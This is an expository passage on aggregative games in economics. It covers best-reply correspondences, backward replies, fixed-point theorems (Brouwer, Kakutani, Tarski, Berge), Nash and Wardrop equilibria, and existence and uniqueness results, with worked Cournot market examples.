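# Best-reply correspondences in aggregative games and their fixed points as equilibria

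## Games in which players respond to a total

In an aggregative game, each player's payoff depends on the player's own action and on the aggregate, a single summary of everyone's actions that is usually their sum or average. A wheat farmer, for instance, need not know how much each neighbour harvested, because the price depends only on the total harvest. The main technique is to guess the aggregate, work out the players' best replies, and look for a guess that those replies reproduce. Such a guess is a fixed point, and the replies that produce it form an equilibrium.

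In 1838, before game theory existed, Augustin Cournot analysed the first game of this kind, in which producers each choose an output and sell at a price that depends on the total. Reinhard Selten identified the general class in a German monograph of 1970 and, as Cornes and Hartley (2005) note in *The Geometry of Aggregative Games*, named it "aggregative". He proved that an equilibrium exists by adding up the players' replies to a total and finding a fixed point of the sum. Schmeidler (1973), in *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games*, treated games with a continuum of players, none of whom can affect the outcome alone. In 1994 Luis Corchón published the first general treatment of how these equilibria respond to entry, taxes or shocks. The working paper behind it, *Comparative Statics for Market Games* (Corchón 1993), quotes Martin Shubik's remark that such games have "much more structure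 than a game selected at random", and that nobody had yet explored in depth how this structure affects their equilibria.

### A market with three firms

Three firms sell the same good. Firm i chooses an output xᵢ between 0 and 12, total output is X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and the price is 12 − X. Each unit costs firm 1 one unit of money to make, firm 2 two and firm 3 three. In the vocabulary of game theory the firms are players, the outputs are their actions, a list with one action for each player is a profile, and the profits are payoffs:

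πᵢ = (12 − X − cᵢ) xᵢ, with c₁ = 1, c₂ = 2, c₃ = 3.

The rivals' outputs enter only through X. (The formula allows a negative price when X exceeds 12. Nothing turns on this, since a firm facing such a price does best to produce nothing.)

Suppose every firm produces 3. Then X = 9, the price is 3, and the profits are 6, 3 and 0. Firm 3 can do better. Write Y for the combined output of a firm's rivals, here 6. Firm 3's profit from an output x is x(9 − Y − x), a parabola that crosses zero at x = 0 and at x = 9 − Y and peaks halfway between them, at 1.5. Cutting output to 1.5 lifts the price to 4.5 and the profit to 2.25. The same reasoning gives every firm's best reply to the output of its rivals:

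bᵢ(Y) = (12 − cᵢ − Y)/2, or 0 where this is negative.

Against the same rival output of 6, firm 1 would rather produce 2.5 and firm 2 would rather produce 2.

A Nash equilibrium is a profile from which no player can gain by changing their own action while the others keep theirs. Corchón writes the condition with the total in it. A profile with actions xᵢ* and total X* is an equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative action xᵢ,

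uᵢ(xᵢ*, X*) ≥ uᵢ(xᵢ, X* − xᵢ* + xᵢ),

where uᵢ is the player's payoff. The second total differs from the first because a player who deviates takes the old action out of the sum and puts the new one in.

### Replies as sets, equilibria as fixed points

The three best replies together form the joint best reply, a rule that sends each profile to the profile of best replies to it. For example, it sends (3, 3, 3) to (2.5, 2, 1.5). A fixed point is a profile that the rule sends to itself. This happens exactly when each firm's output is already its best reply to the other two, so no firm can gain by changing it. The fixed points are therefore the Nash equilibria, and (3.5, 2.5, 1.5) is one of them.

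In this market each firm has exactly one best reply. In other games a player may have several, tied for the highest payoff, so best replies are described by a correspondence, a rule that assigns a set of points to each point. The best-reply correspondence assigns the set of all payoff-maximising actions. A fixed point of a correspondence F is a point x that belongs to F(x). Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defines an equilibrium as a fixed point of this kind. One profile "counters" another if each action in it is a best reply to the other players' actions in the second, and an equilibrium is a profile that counters itself. Nash's existence proof uses two properties of the correspondence, a closed graph and convex values.

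The graph of a correspondence F from [0, 1] to itself is the set of points (x, y) with y in F(x). The graph is closed if it contains every point that its own points approach. For example, suppose F(x) = {1} for every x below ½ and F(x) = {0} for every x above ½. The graph's points approach (½, 1) from the left and (½, 0) from the right, so the graph is closed only if it contains both of these points.

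The value at x is the vertical slice of the graph above x, and it is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. If the slice above ½ consists only of the ends of the two horizontal pieces, it is not convex because the points between them are missing. Adding the vertical segment that joins the two ends makes it convex.

The best-reply correspondence has a closed graph if payoffs are continuous and the set of actions is fixed, closed and bounded, because the limit of best replies to a converging sequence of totals is a best reply to the limiting total. It has convex values if the payoff has a single peak or a single plateau in the player's own action. A firm that must pay a fixed cost to open can have non-convex best replies, because at some level of rival output it does equally well by staying shut or by producing a sizeable amount, and worse by producing anything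 in between. In Nash's games, the players randomise over finitely many options and care about the expected payoff, so any mixture of two best replies is also a best reply.

### The theorems of Brouwer, Kakutani and Tarski

By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous single-valued function from a nonempty, convex and compact (closed and bounded) finite-dimensional set to itself has a fixed point. On an interval this is nearly obvious, since a curve drawn from the left side of a square to the right side without lifting the pen must meet the diagonal.

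Kakutani (1941), in *A Generalization of Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem*, extended Brouwer's theorem to correspondences. If F assigns to each point of a nonempty, compact, convex set of finite dimension a nonempty convex subset of that set, and if F has a closed graph, then some x belongs to F(x). Brouwer's theorem is the case in which every F(x) has exactly one element.

To prove the theorem, we divide the set into small cells (triangles, if the set is a triangle), pick any one element of F at each corner, and interpolate linearly between the corners. The resulting function is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point, which is a weighted average of the replies picked at the corners of its cell. We then make the cells finer and finer, and pass to a subsequence along which the fixed points, the replies and the weights all converge. The corners of the cells containing the fixed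 points converge to the same limit x₀ as the fixed points. The limiting replies belong to F(x₀) because the graph is closed, and their weighted average belongs to F(x₀) because F(x₀) is convex. This average is x₀, so x₀ is a fixed point of F.

Suppose F(x) is {1} for x below ½ and {0} for x above ½. The interpolated function then drops steeply from 1 to 0 near ½ and crosses the diagonal there, so the limit point is ½, the equally weighted average of the replies 1 and 0. Whether ½ is a fixed point depends on F(½). If F(½) = {1}, every value of F is convex, but the graph is not closed because it lacks the point (½, 0), and F has no fixed point. If F(½) = {0, 1}, the graph is closed, but F(½) is not convex, and again there is no fixed point. If F(½) = [0, 1], then ½ is a fixed point.

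A fixed point can also fail to exist when one of the other conditions does not hold. On the unbounded half-line from 0 upwards, the function x + 1 has no fixed point. On the numbers above 0 and up to 1, the function x/2 has none either, because the only candidate, 0, is not in the set. A ring is not convex, and a quarter turn moves every point of it. In the three-firm market, the cap of 12 on each output keeps the set of profiles compact.

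Tarski's theorem uses order instead of continuity and convexity. Tarski (1955) proves in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications* that every increasing function from a complete lattice to itself has a least and a greatest fixed point. A complete lattice is an ordered set in which every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Examples are a closed interval, the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and a box of vectors compared coordinate by coordinate.

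Let u be the least upper bound of all points x with x ≤ f(x). For each such x, x ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u), so f(u) is also an upper bound and u ≤ f(u). Applying f to both sides gives f(u) ≤ f(f(u)), so f(u) is one of these points. Therefore f(u) ≤ u, and so f(u) = u.

An increasing function can jump only upwards, so a jump cannot take its graph from above the diagonal to below it. Completeness ensures that the domain has no hole where the fixed point should be. For example, the increasing function (x + ½)/2 has a fixed point on [0, 1], but none if ½ is removed from the interval. The theorem suits games in which the players' actions reinforce one another, as when firms raise their prices when a rival does. It does not apply directly to the three-firm market, where a firm's best reply falls as its rivals produce more.

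### What one number saves

In Nash's construction, an equilibrium is a fixed point in the space of action profiles, which has fifty dimensions if fifty firms each choose one number. In an aggregative game, a player's best reply depends on the others' actions only through their total, so equilibria can be found by searching over a single number, the total X of all players' actions. For each X, a player's backward reply is the set of actions the player could take in an equilibrium with that total. X is an equilibrium total if one action can be chosen from each player's backward reply so that the actions sum to X. This condition can be checked on a graph over an interval of totals.

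The aggregate, such as industry output, pollution or inflation, is also often what the analyst wants to know. *Aggregate Comparative Statics* makes this point and adds that how each player's action responds to a change in the environment follows from how the aggregate responds. The paper defines an aggregate broadly enough to include a product of the actions or a moment of their distribution, as well as a sum.

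Four applications recur throughout the literature.

| Game | Action xᵢ | Total X | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output competition | output | industry output | P(X)xᵢ − cᵢ(xᵢ), with price P and cost cᵢ |
| Contest for a prize V | spending | all spending | V·xᵢ/X − xᵢ |
| Public good | contribution out of income mᵢ | all contributions | uᵢ(mᵢ − xᵢ, X) |
| Congestion | trips on a road | traffic | xᵢ(vᵢ − t(X)), with value vᵢ and delay cost t per trip |

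The contest shows why Kakutani's theorem requires a best-reply correspondence to have nonempty values. If the rivals spend nothing, any positive sum wins the whole prize, so a player who spends a positive sum could always gain by spending less. Spending nothing, however, wins nothing, so no best reply exists. Cornes and Hartley therefore let payoffs be discontinuous at the profile in which everyone chooses zero, and claim a closed graph only away from that profile. In a congestion game on a road network, each road has its own total, so the aggregate is a list of numbers.

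The aggregative form does not by itself restrict behaviour much. With two players it restricts nothing, since X − xᵢ is the other player's action. Corchón proves that, with more players, any list of continuous, strictly decreasing functions can serve as the best replies of some aggregative game. Given such a function f, let the player's payoff be q(xᵢ) − xᵢY, where Y = X − xᵢ is the others' total and q is a function whose derivative is the inverse of f. The marginal payoff is f⁻¹(xᵢ) − Y, which is zero exactly when xᵢ = f(Y). The total makes equilibria easier to find, but determining how many there are or which way they move therefore requires further assumptions on payoffs.

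### A continuum of players

In a market with thousands of buyers or a city with a million drivers, each person's effect on the total is tiny. A model with a continuum of players makes this effect exactly zero. The players are the points t of the interval [0, 1], a profile is a function x(t), and the integral ∫x(t)dt replaces the sum, provided x is integrable. If the players in the first half of the interval choose 4 and the rest choose 0, the aggregate is 2. With a thousand players, each with weight 1/1000, one player switching from 0 to 4 would raise the aggregate by 0.004. In the continuum, the same switch changes nothing because a single point has no length. Schmeidler called such games nonatomic.

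Having a continuum of players also loosens the requirement that best-reply sets be convex. Suppose every player's best reply is 1 when the average action is below ½ and 0 when it is above, and that both are best replies when it is exactly ½. This correspondence has no fixed point, because ½ is not a best reply to an average of ½. But if half the players choose 1 and half choose 0, the average is ½ and everyone is playing a best reply to it. Schmeidler proved more generally that, under mild regularity conditions, there is an equilibrium in which almost every player uses a pure strategy if payoffs depend on the other players only through integrals of their actions.

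## Writing down the best reply: three versions that are easily confused

To search over a single total, we need each player's best reply in terms of that total. We can write it in three ways, which differ in what stays fixed while the player considers changing their action. Let uᵢ(x, X) be player i's payoff from action x when the total, including x, is X. Let S be the total of the other players' actions, called Y in the three-firm example. Actions are nonnegative numbers.

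- Bᵢ(S), the reply to the others' total, is the set of actions x that maximise uᵢ(x, S + x). The others stay at S, and the total moves one for one with x.
- Rᵢ(X), the backward reply, is the set of actions x that belong to Bᵢ(X − x). Here X already contains x, so the others must account for the rest.
- Tᵢ(X), the reply to a fixed aggregate, is the set of actions x that maximise uᵢ(x, X). The aggregate stays at X whatever the player does.

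### Two firms, three answers

Two firms sell at the price 12 − X. Each chooses an output x between 0 and 12, which costs x²/2 to produce. Against a rival output of S the profit is (12 − S − x)x − x²/2. Its derivative, 12 − S − 3x, is zero at

B(S) = (12 − S)/3.

For the backward reply we put S = X − x into this formula. Then 3x = 12 − X + x, and so

R(X) = (12 − X)/2.

A firm that treats the price as beyond its influence maximises (12 − X)x − x²/2. It produces up to the point where its marginal cost, x, equals the price:

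T(X) = 12 − X.

Where a formula turns negative, the reply is 0.

Two backward replies add up to 12 − X, which equals X when X = 6. Each firm then produces 3, and since B(3) = 3 this is the Nash equilibrium. Two replies of the type T add up to 24 − 2X, which equals X when X = 8. Each firm produces 4 and sells at a price of 4, equal to its marginal cost. This is the price-taking outcome of perfect competition, and it is not a Nash equilibrium. Against a rival output of 4, a firm does best to cut its own output to 8/3, which raises its profit from 8 to 10⅔. Another slip is to put the total into B as if it were the rival's output. The equation 2(12 − X)/3 = X gives X = 4.8, with 2.4 from each firm, but B(2.4) is 3.2. (The total of 4.8 happens to be what the two firms would choose as a cartel.)

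At an interior optimum, R solves ∂u/∂x + ∂u/∂X = 0, while T solves ∂u/∂x = 0, without the second term. In this market that term is −x, the revenue the firm loses on its whole output when one more unit lowers the price.

Leaving the term out can reverse the direction of the reply. Suppose two players choose actions between 0 and 12 and each has the payoff 6x + xX − X² − x². Then B(S) = (6 − S)/2, which falls as the other player does more, but T(X) = (6 + X)/2, which rises with X. The Nash total is 4, but the only total consistent with T is 24, with both players choosing 12. Daron Acemoglu and Martin Kaae Jensen give the correct test in *Aggregate Comparative Statics*. When the aggregate is a sum and actions are single numbers, a player's best reply falls with the others' total if ∂²u/∂x∂X + ∂²u/∂X² is never positive, so the sign of ∂²u/∂x∂X alone is not enough.

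### The equilibrium totals are the fixed points of the summed backward replies

ΣRᵢ(X) denotes the set of all sums of one action from each player's Rᵢ(X). It is empty if any player's Rᵢ(X) is empty. X is an equilibrium total exactly when it belongs to ΣRᵢ(X).

Suppose first that the actions xᵢ* form an equilibrium with total X. For each player i, the others' actions sum to X − xᵢ*, so xᵢ* belongs to Bᵢ(X − xᵢ*), which means it belongs to Rᵢ(X). The xᵢ* sum to X, so X belongs to ΣRᵢ(X).

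Suppose that X belongs to ΣRᵢ(X). Then there are actions xᵢ in Rᵢ(X) that sum to X. Each xᵢ is a best reply to X − xᵢ. Because the actions sum to X, the other players' actions sum to X − xᵢ. So every player is playing a best reply to the others, and the profile is an equilibrium.

Selten, who first used this reduction to one dimension, called the single player's rule the *Einpassungsfunktion*, roughly the "fitting-in function". Later writers gave it several other names, including "inclusive reaction function" and "backward reaction correspondence", which Dickson (2017) lists in *Multiple-aggregate games*. Cornes and Hartley (2001), in *Disguised Aggregative Games*, prefer "replacement function", which makes the definition easier to remember. If we take an amount y away from the total X and the player's best reply to what is left is exactly y, the player has replaced the missing amount, and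 y belongs to Rᵢ(X). In the two-firm market with X = 9, taking away 3 leaves 6, and the best reply to 6 is 2, so 3 is not in R(9). Taking away 1.5 leaves 7.5, and the best reply to 7.5 is 1.5, so R(9) = 1.5. Dividing R by X gives the player's share function, and the shares sum to one in equilibrium.

The second half of the proof also shows how to recover the individual actions. In the three-firm market with unit costs of 1, 2 and 3, Bᵢ(S) = (12 − cᵢ − S)/2 gives Rᵢ(X) = 12 − cᵢ − X. The Rᵢ sum to 30 − 3X, which equals X at X = 7.5. Substituting this into each Rᵢ gives the outputs 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5.

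A firm's backward reply is 0 wherever its formula is negative. If firm 3's cost rises to 9, the three formulas sum to 24 − 3X. Setting this equal to X gives a total of 6, at which firm 3 would produce −3. But firm 3's backward reply is 0 for every total above 3, so only the other two firms produce. Their formulas sum to 21 − 2X, which equals X when the total is 7, and the outputs are then 4, 3 and 0.

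### How a backward reply can misbehave

Cornes and Hartley obtain the graph of Rᵢ from the graph of Bᵢ with the linear map that sends each point (S, x) to (S + x, x), which shifts the point right by its height x.

The set R(X) may be empty for some totals X, although B(S) never is. In the two-firm market, a firm that faces no rival output produces 4, so the leftmost point of the graph of B moves from (0, 4) to (4, 4). R(X) is therefore empty for X below 4. No equilibrium can have a total below 4, because S + B(S) is at least 4 for every S.

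Other totals may have many replies. As *Aggregate Comparative Statics* recounts, Selten proved that Rᵢ(X) has at most one element if the best reply is a function with a slope above −1. In that case S + Bᵢ(S) rises with S, so each total can come from only one S. Along a stretch where the slope is exactly −1, S + Bᵢ(S) is constant, so all the replies on that stretch belong to the same total. Suppose each contributor to a public good has the payoff 4√X − x. Everyone then wants a total of 4 and makes up any shortfall, so Rᵢ(4) is the entire interval from 0 to 4. Any division of 4 among the contributors is an equilibrium.

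When the best reply has a slope below −1, the backward reply can contain separate values with gaps between them. Let B(S) be 4 for S up to 1, fall linearly to 0 at S = 3, and stay at 0 from there on. The payoff −(x − B(X − x))² produces this best reply. A total of 4 arises from S = 0 with x = 4, S = 2 with x = 2, and S = 4 with x = 0, so R(4) = {0, 2, 4}. The best reply is continuous, but the backward reply is not convex-valued, so Kakutani's theorem may not apply to ΣRᵢ even when it applies to the joint best reply.

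Two players of this kind have three equilibria, (0, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 0), all with total 4. When the backward replies have several elements, we recover the actions by choosing one element per player so that the elements sum to X. Choosing 4 for both players gives a total of 8, and (4, 4) is not an equilibrium.

### When the aggregate really is fixed

In a game with a continuum of players, no single player's action changes the aggregate, so the others' aggregate equals the whole aggregate. Bᵢ(X), Rᵢ(X) and Tᵢ(X) are then the same set, so we can use T, which is the simplest to compute.

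With finitely many players, T describes people who ignore their own effect on the aggregate, such as a driver who picks the fastest road at the current level of traffic without counting the delay their own car adds. A profile in which everyone's action is a best reply of this kind is a Wardrop equilibrium. *Distributed Algorithm for Robust Wardrop Equilibrium in Uncertain Aggregative Congestion Games* (2026) uses the same definition for congestion games with uncertain costs. The proof of the equivalence carries over with Tᵢ in place of Rᵢ, so X is a Wardrop total exactly when it belongs to ΣTᵢ(X).

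*Semi-decentralized generalized Nash equilibrium seeking in monotone aggregative games* (2020) compares Nash and Wardrop equilibria when N players' costs depend on the average action. A Nash player who considers switching to y counts the contribution y/N to the average, while a Wardrop player treats the average as fixed. This contribution shrinks as N grows, so the Wardrop profile approximates the Nash profile in large games. The Wardrop profile is also a natural prediction when players do not know N, since they cannot work out their own weight in the average. *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* (2017) bounds the distance between the two equilibria by a quantity that shrinks as N grows.

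With only a few players the difference matters, and it is even larger when costs are constant. In the original three-firm market, a firm that takes the price as given earns the same margin on every unit, so it wants to produce 12 if the price is above its cost and nothing if the price is below it. If the two are equal, any output is a best reply. The only total consistent with these replies is 11, all produced by firm 1 at a price of 1, compared with a Nash total of 7.5.

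### Berge's maximum theorem

A fixed-point argument needs best replies to exist and limits of best replies to be best replies themselves. Claude Berge's maximum theorem of 1959 provides both. Let u(x, s) be a continuous function of an action x and a parameter s, and F(s) the set of feasible actions at s, nonempty and compact. *Berge's Maximum Theorem for Noncompact Image Sets* (2013) gives the standard version: if F is continuous, the highest attainable payoff varies continuously with s, and the set of maximisers is compact and upper hemicontinuous in s. Upper hemicontinuity means that the set cannot suddenly expand as s moves away from a point, though it may suddenly shrink. If all actions lie in one compact set and the sets of maximisers are closed, upper hemicontinuity is equivalent to having a closed graph.

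For Bᵢ the parameter is S, the payoff is uᵢ(x, S + x) and the feasible set never changes, so F is continuous. The set of best replies is nonempty because a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. To see that the graph is closed, let xₙ be a best reply to Sₙ, and let xₙ and Sₙ converge to x and S. For every alternative action y,

uᵢ(xₙ, Sₙ + xₙ) ≥ uᵢ(y, Sₙ + y).

Both sides converge, so uᵢ(x, S + x) ≥ uᵢ(y, S + y), and x is a best reply to S. The same argument works for Tᵢ with X as the parameter. The backward reply inherits the closed graph from Bᵢ, so if xₙ belongs to Bᵢ(Xₙ − xₙ), and Xₙ and xₙ converge to X and x, then x belongs to Bᵢ(X − x). Its values are also compact, but some may be empty.

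Continuity of F requires that limits of feasible actions be feasible, and that every action feasible at s be the limit of actions feasible nearby. The second requirement can fail when the rules make one player's options depend on the others. Suppose a regulator lets a firm produce up to 2 while its rivals' total output S is at most 1, and only up to 1 when S is higher. If the firm's profit rises with its output, its best reply is 2 for S up to 1 and 1 beyond that. The graph lacks the point (1, 1), so it is not closed. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) also proves a weaker form of the theorem that needs only the first requirement, so it still applies here. It guarantees that the best attainable payoff at a point is never below any limit of the best attainable payoffs at points approaching it, though it may be above one, as it is here at S = 1.

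The payoff need not be fully continuous either. *Aggregate Comparative Statics* assumes compact action sets and payoffs that are continuous in the other players' actions. It allows a payoff, as a function of the whole profile, to be higher at a point than nearby, but not lower than the values it approaches there. A fixed cost of opening satisfies these conditions, because profit jumps down as soon as output leaves zero. If each firm in the two-firm market must pay 6 to open, the most it can earn before that payment is (12 − S)²/6, which covers the 6 as long as S is at most 6. At S = 6 the firm is indifferent between 0 and 2, so B(6) = {0, 2}. The graph is closed but has a gap, which the slide to the right turns into an overlap, where R(X) contains both 0 and (12 − X)/2 for every total X from 6 to 8.

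Many models let output be any number from 0 upwards, and the set of such numbers is not compact. The usual remedy is to cap output at a level no sensible player would exceed, like the cap of 12 in the examples. *Berge's Maximum Theorem for Noncompact Image Sets* removes the need for a cap by requiring, in effect, that the actions with at least a given payoff form a compact set.

### Which aggregates allow a backward reply

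The equivalence proof relies on the fact that the total and a player's own action together reveal what the others are doing, through S = X − x. Some other aggregates share this property. An aggregate g is additively separable if

g(x₁, …, xₙ) = H(h₁(x₁) + … + hₙ(xₙ))

for strictly increasing functions H and hᵢ. The product of positive actions is of this form, with logarithms for the hᵢ and the exponential function for H. If we rename the actions zᵢ = hᵢ(xᵢ), the aggregate becomes a function of a plain sum, and everything above applies.

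Cornes and Hartley use this change of variable on firms that sell different varieties of a product. In one of their examples, with suitable numbers, two firms sell quantities q₁ and q₂ at the prices (12 − √q₁ − √q₂)/√qᵢ, and each unit costs ½. With xᵢ = √qᵢ, firm i's revenue is (12 − X)xᵢ and its cost is xᵢ²/2. These are the same revenues and costs as in the two-firm market above, so X = 6, each xᵢ is 3, and each firm sells 9 units at a price of 2.

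Cornes and Hartley also prove a converse. Suppose that g is twice continuously differentiable and rises in every action, and that its derivative with respect to xᵢ is a function φᵢ(xᵢ, Q) of only xᵢ and the value Q of the aggregate. Then g is additively separable. Differentiating φᵢ with respect to another action xⱼ gives φⱼ·∂φᵢ/∂Q. Taking the derivatives in the opposite order gives φᵢ·∂φⱼ/∂Q, and the two must be equal. Hence log φᵢ and log φⱼ have the same derivative with respect to Q. That derivative depends only on xᵢ and Q, and also only on xⱼ and Q, so it depends on Q alone. Therefore φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ)k(Q), with the same function k for every player once we absorb constants into the fᵢ. If K is a function whose derivative is 1/k, then K(g) has the derivatives fᵢ(xᵢ), so it is a sum of functions of single actions.

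The step that leaves only Q needs a third player, whose action can adjust to keep Q fixed while xᵢ changes and xⱼ stays the same. With two players, x₁ and Q determine x₂, so the assumption on the derivatives restricts nothing. Cornes and Hartley (2012), in *Fully aggregative games*, later called games "fully aggregative" if both payoffs and marginal payoffs depend only on the player's own action and a common function of all players' actions. They showed that each such game is strategically equivalent to one in which the aggregate is a simple sum.

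The aggregate g = x₁x₂ + x₃² does not give a well-defined R₁. Let player 1's payoff be g − x₁²/2, which depends only on x₁ and g. Player 1's best reply is x₁ = x₂. The profiles (1, 1, 2) and (1, 4, 1) both have x₁ = 1 and g = 5, but player 1's best reply is 1 in the first and 4 in the second, so these values do not determine whether 1 belongs to R₁(5).

In 2010 Jensen defined a wider class, the quasi-aggregative games, in order to prove that equilibria exist even where best replies jump. In such a game each player's payoff depends on xᵢ and on one number σᵢ(x₋ᵢ), where x₋ᵢ is the list of the others' actions and σᵢ is a continuous "interaction function". A single aggregate g must tie these numbers together, so that for every player

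g(x) = Fᵢ(σᵢ(x₋ᵢ), xᵢ),

where Fᵢ is a continuous "shift function". For a sum, σᵢ is S and Fᵢ adds xᵢ to it. If Fᵢ is strictly increasing in σᵢ, then Q and xᵢ determine σᵢ, and the backward reply makes sense as before.

The wider class of quasi-aggregative games includes games whose aggregate is the highest of all the actions, as in a contest for the top bid. The interaction function is the highest action among the others, and the shift function takes the larger of that and xᵢ. But if player 1 bids 5 and the highest bid is 5, the others' highest bid could be anything up to 5, so the aggregate and the player's own action are not enough to define Rᵢ. The aggregate x₁x₂ + x₃² falls outside even this class. Its value at x₁ = 0 determines x₃, and its value at x₁ = 1 then determines x₂, so σ₁ would have to encode two independent numbers in one, which no continuous function can do.

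### Several totals at once

When the aggregate is a list of totals, as on a road network, the definitions of Bᵢ, Rᵢ and Tᵢ and both halves of the equivalence proof still hold if we read X, S and x as vectors. But the search for an equilibrium then runs over as many numbers as there are totals, so we can no longer look for the point where a curve crosses the diagonal. If each player chooses several numbers but only one total of them affects the other players, the search is still over a single number.

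Dickson studies games in which players belong to groups and care about their own group's total and the other groups' totals. Dickson fixes the other groups' totals, uses backward replies to find the equilibrium within one group, and calls the group's total in that equilibrium its "group best response". If each of these within-group games has exactly one equilibrium, the equilibria of the whole game correspond to the combinations of group totals in which each total is the group best response to the others.

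Suppose there are two groups of two firms. A group with total output X sells at the price 12 − X − Z/2, where Z is the other group's total, and a firm that produces x has cost x²/2. With Z fixed, each firm's backward reply is (12 − Z/2 − X)/2. The two replies in a group sum to X when X = 6 − Z/4. Similarly, Z = 6 − X/4 for the other group, so both totals are 4.8 and each firm produces 2.4. We only had to solve for the two group totals instead of the four firms' outputs. If the players care about the other groups only through the sum of all the groups' totals, we can repeat the step at the level of groups and again search over a single number.

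## Finite games with convex best replies: proving that an equilibrium exists and is unique

A total X is an equilibrium total if it belongs to ΣRᵢ(X), but such a total need not exist. The standard existence proof goes back to the whole profile of actions, because the best replies Bᵢ satisfy the conditions of Kakutani's theorem under mild assumptions and the backward replies Rᵢ often do not. We check three conditions, in this order:

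1. Each player's actions form a closed, bounded interval [0, wᵢ]. The set of profiles is then a box, which is nonempty, compact and convex.
2. Each payoff uᵢ(x, X) is continuous. By Berge's theorem, Bᵢ(S) is then never empty, and Bᵢ has a closed graph.
3. For every total S of the others, the payoff uᵢ(x, S + x) is quasi-concave in x, which means that once it has fallen it never rises again. Bᵢ(S) is then an interval, because the payoff cannot dip between two maximisers.

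The joint best reply maps a profile x with total X to the box B₁(X − x₁) × … × Bₙ(X − xₙ). This box is nonempty and convex because each side is a nonempty interval, and the joint best reply has a closed graph because each Bᵢ has one. By Kakutani's theorem, some profile belongs to its own joint best reply and is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

In *Aggregate Comparative Statics*, Acemoglu and Jensen use this argument for games with smooth payoffs. They add that a smallest and a largest equilibrium total always exist. The equilibria form a closed subset of the box, and the total is a continuous function of the profile, so it attains a minimum and a maximum on that subset.

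### Letting the total move with the action

In the third condition, the total changes as the player's own action changes. A payoff can be quasi-concave at every fixed total and still fail this condition. Suppose a firm has no costs and can produce up to 9 units. The price is 6 − X, but it never falls below 1 because the government buys any amount at that price. At a fixed total, the firm's profit is linear in its output and therefore quasi-concave. Without rivals, the firm earns 9 by selling 3 units at a price of 3, only 5 by selling 5 units at a price of 1, and 9 again by selling 9 units at a price of 1. Its set of best replies is {3, 9}, which is not convex. Games with non-convex sets of best replies may still have equilibria, but proving it takes the methods of the next section.

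If payoffs are twice differentiable, it is enough that the second derivative of uᵢ(x, S + x) with respect to x is never positive. For a firm with price function P and cost function c, this derivative is 2P′(X) + xP″(X) − c″(x). Cornes and Hartley assume that the price falls with output, that the industry's revenue XP(X) is strictly concave, and that costs are convex. The first two terms can then be rewritten as

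2(1 − x/X)P′ + (x/X)(2P′ + XP″).

The weights on 2P′ and 2P′ + XP″ lie between 0 and 1 and sum to one. Since both terms are negative, so is their weighted sum.

### Why the total alone is not enough

Kakutani's theorem does not apply to ΣRᵢ in the same way, because Rᵢ(X) is empty at totals below the smallest value of S + Bᵢ(S) and may contain several separate values if Bᵢ falls with a slope below −1. In the earlier example, the player's best reply is 4 for S up to 1, falls linearly to 0 at S = 3 and stays there. If a second player always chooses 2, all three conditions hold for a suitable choice of payoffs, and the equilibrium is (2, 2), since B₁(2) = 2.

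R₁ can contain several replies for the same total X. For X from 4 to 5, R₁(X) contains 0, 2X − 6 and 4, and above 5 it contains only 0. If we always pick the largest reply and add the second player's strategy, 2, the sum is 6 for totals from 4 to 5 and 2 for totals above 5. The sum therefore drops from above X to below X at X = 5, although 5 is not an equilibrium total. The equilibrium uses the reply 2X − 6, and solving 2X − 6 + 2 = X gives X = 4.

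If every Bᵢ is a continuous function with a slope above −1, the graph cannot fold, because S + Bᵢ(S) rises continuously with S. Each Rᵢ is therefore a continuous function on the totals from Bᵢ(0) upwards. Let M be the largest of the numbers Bᵢ(0). At X = M one player's backward reply is M, so the backward replies sum to at least M. At totals above w₁ + … + wₙ they sum to less than X. By the intermediate value theorem they sum to exactly X at some total X ≥ M, which proves existence without Kakutani's theorem.

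The three-firm market is of this kind, since each best reply has a slope of −½ or 0. The backward replies 12 − cᵢ − X all exist from X = 5.5, firm 1's monopoly output, upwards. Their sum is 30 − 3X up to X = 9, where firm 3 stops producing. The sum falls from 13.5 at X = 5.5 to 3 at X = 9 and never rises after that, so it equals X only at X = 7.5. The equilibrium we found earlier, with outputs of 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5, is therefore the only one. At the price of 4.5, each firm's profit per unit equals its output, and the profits are 12.25, 6.25 and 2.25.

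### Strong concavity

This market has only one equilibrium because the sum of the backward replies falls. Corchón gives a general condition for this in terms of the marginal payoff

Dᵢ(x, X) = ∂uᵢ/∂x + ∂uᵢ/∂X,

the rate at which player i's payoff changes as the player does more and the others stay put. Corchón's condition, strong concavity, requires Dᵢ to be strictly decreasing in x at a fixed X and strictly decreasing in X at a fixed x. In the three-firm market Dᵢ = 12 − cᵢ − X − x, which falls in both.

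A player who does more raises x and X together, so under strong concavity the marginal payoff falls and the payoff is strictly concave. The existence proof therefore applies if actions are bounded. At a best reply strictly between 0 and wᵢ the marginal payoff is zero. If X is higher, x must be lower to keep it at zero, so Rᵢ falls with X wherever the player is active. The sum of the backward replies then meets the diagonal only once. The best reply Bᵢ has the slope

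−(∂Dᵢ/∂X) / (∂Dᵢ/∂x + ∂Dᵢ/∂X),

which lies between −1 and 0.

Assuming strong concavity excludes many standard models. In a contest, or in a market where demand has constant elasticity, a player increases its action as its rivals increase theirs while their total is small, and reduces it once their total is large. The backward reply therefore rises before it falls. To show that such games also have a unique equilibrium, we can work with each player's share of the total instead of the amount it contributes.

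### Shares that fall and must sum to one

Cornes and Hartley draw the graph of Rᵢ with the total X on the horizontal axis and the action x on the vertical axis. Points on one vertical line have the same total. Points on one ray from the origin have the same share σ = x/X of the total. A player is "regular" if Bᵢ(S) is always convex and the graph satisfies two conditions:

- The aggregate crossing condition: every vertical line meets the graph at most once.
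- The radial crossing condition: every ray with a slope σ above 0 and at most 1 meets the graph at most once.

A regular player has only one best reply to each S. If S = 0, every positive action has a share of 1, so the radial condition allows only one of them to be a best reply. Suppose that, for some S above 0, Bᵢ(S) were an interval from x* to x**. The graph of Rᵢ would then contain the segment from (S + x*, x*) to (S + x**, x**), along which both the total and the share rise. By the crossing conditions, no point of the graph outside the segment could have the same total, or the same positive share, as a point on it.

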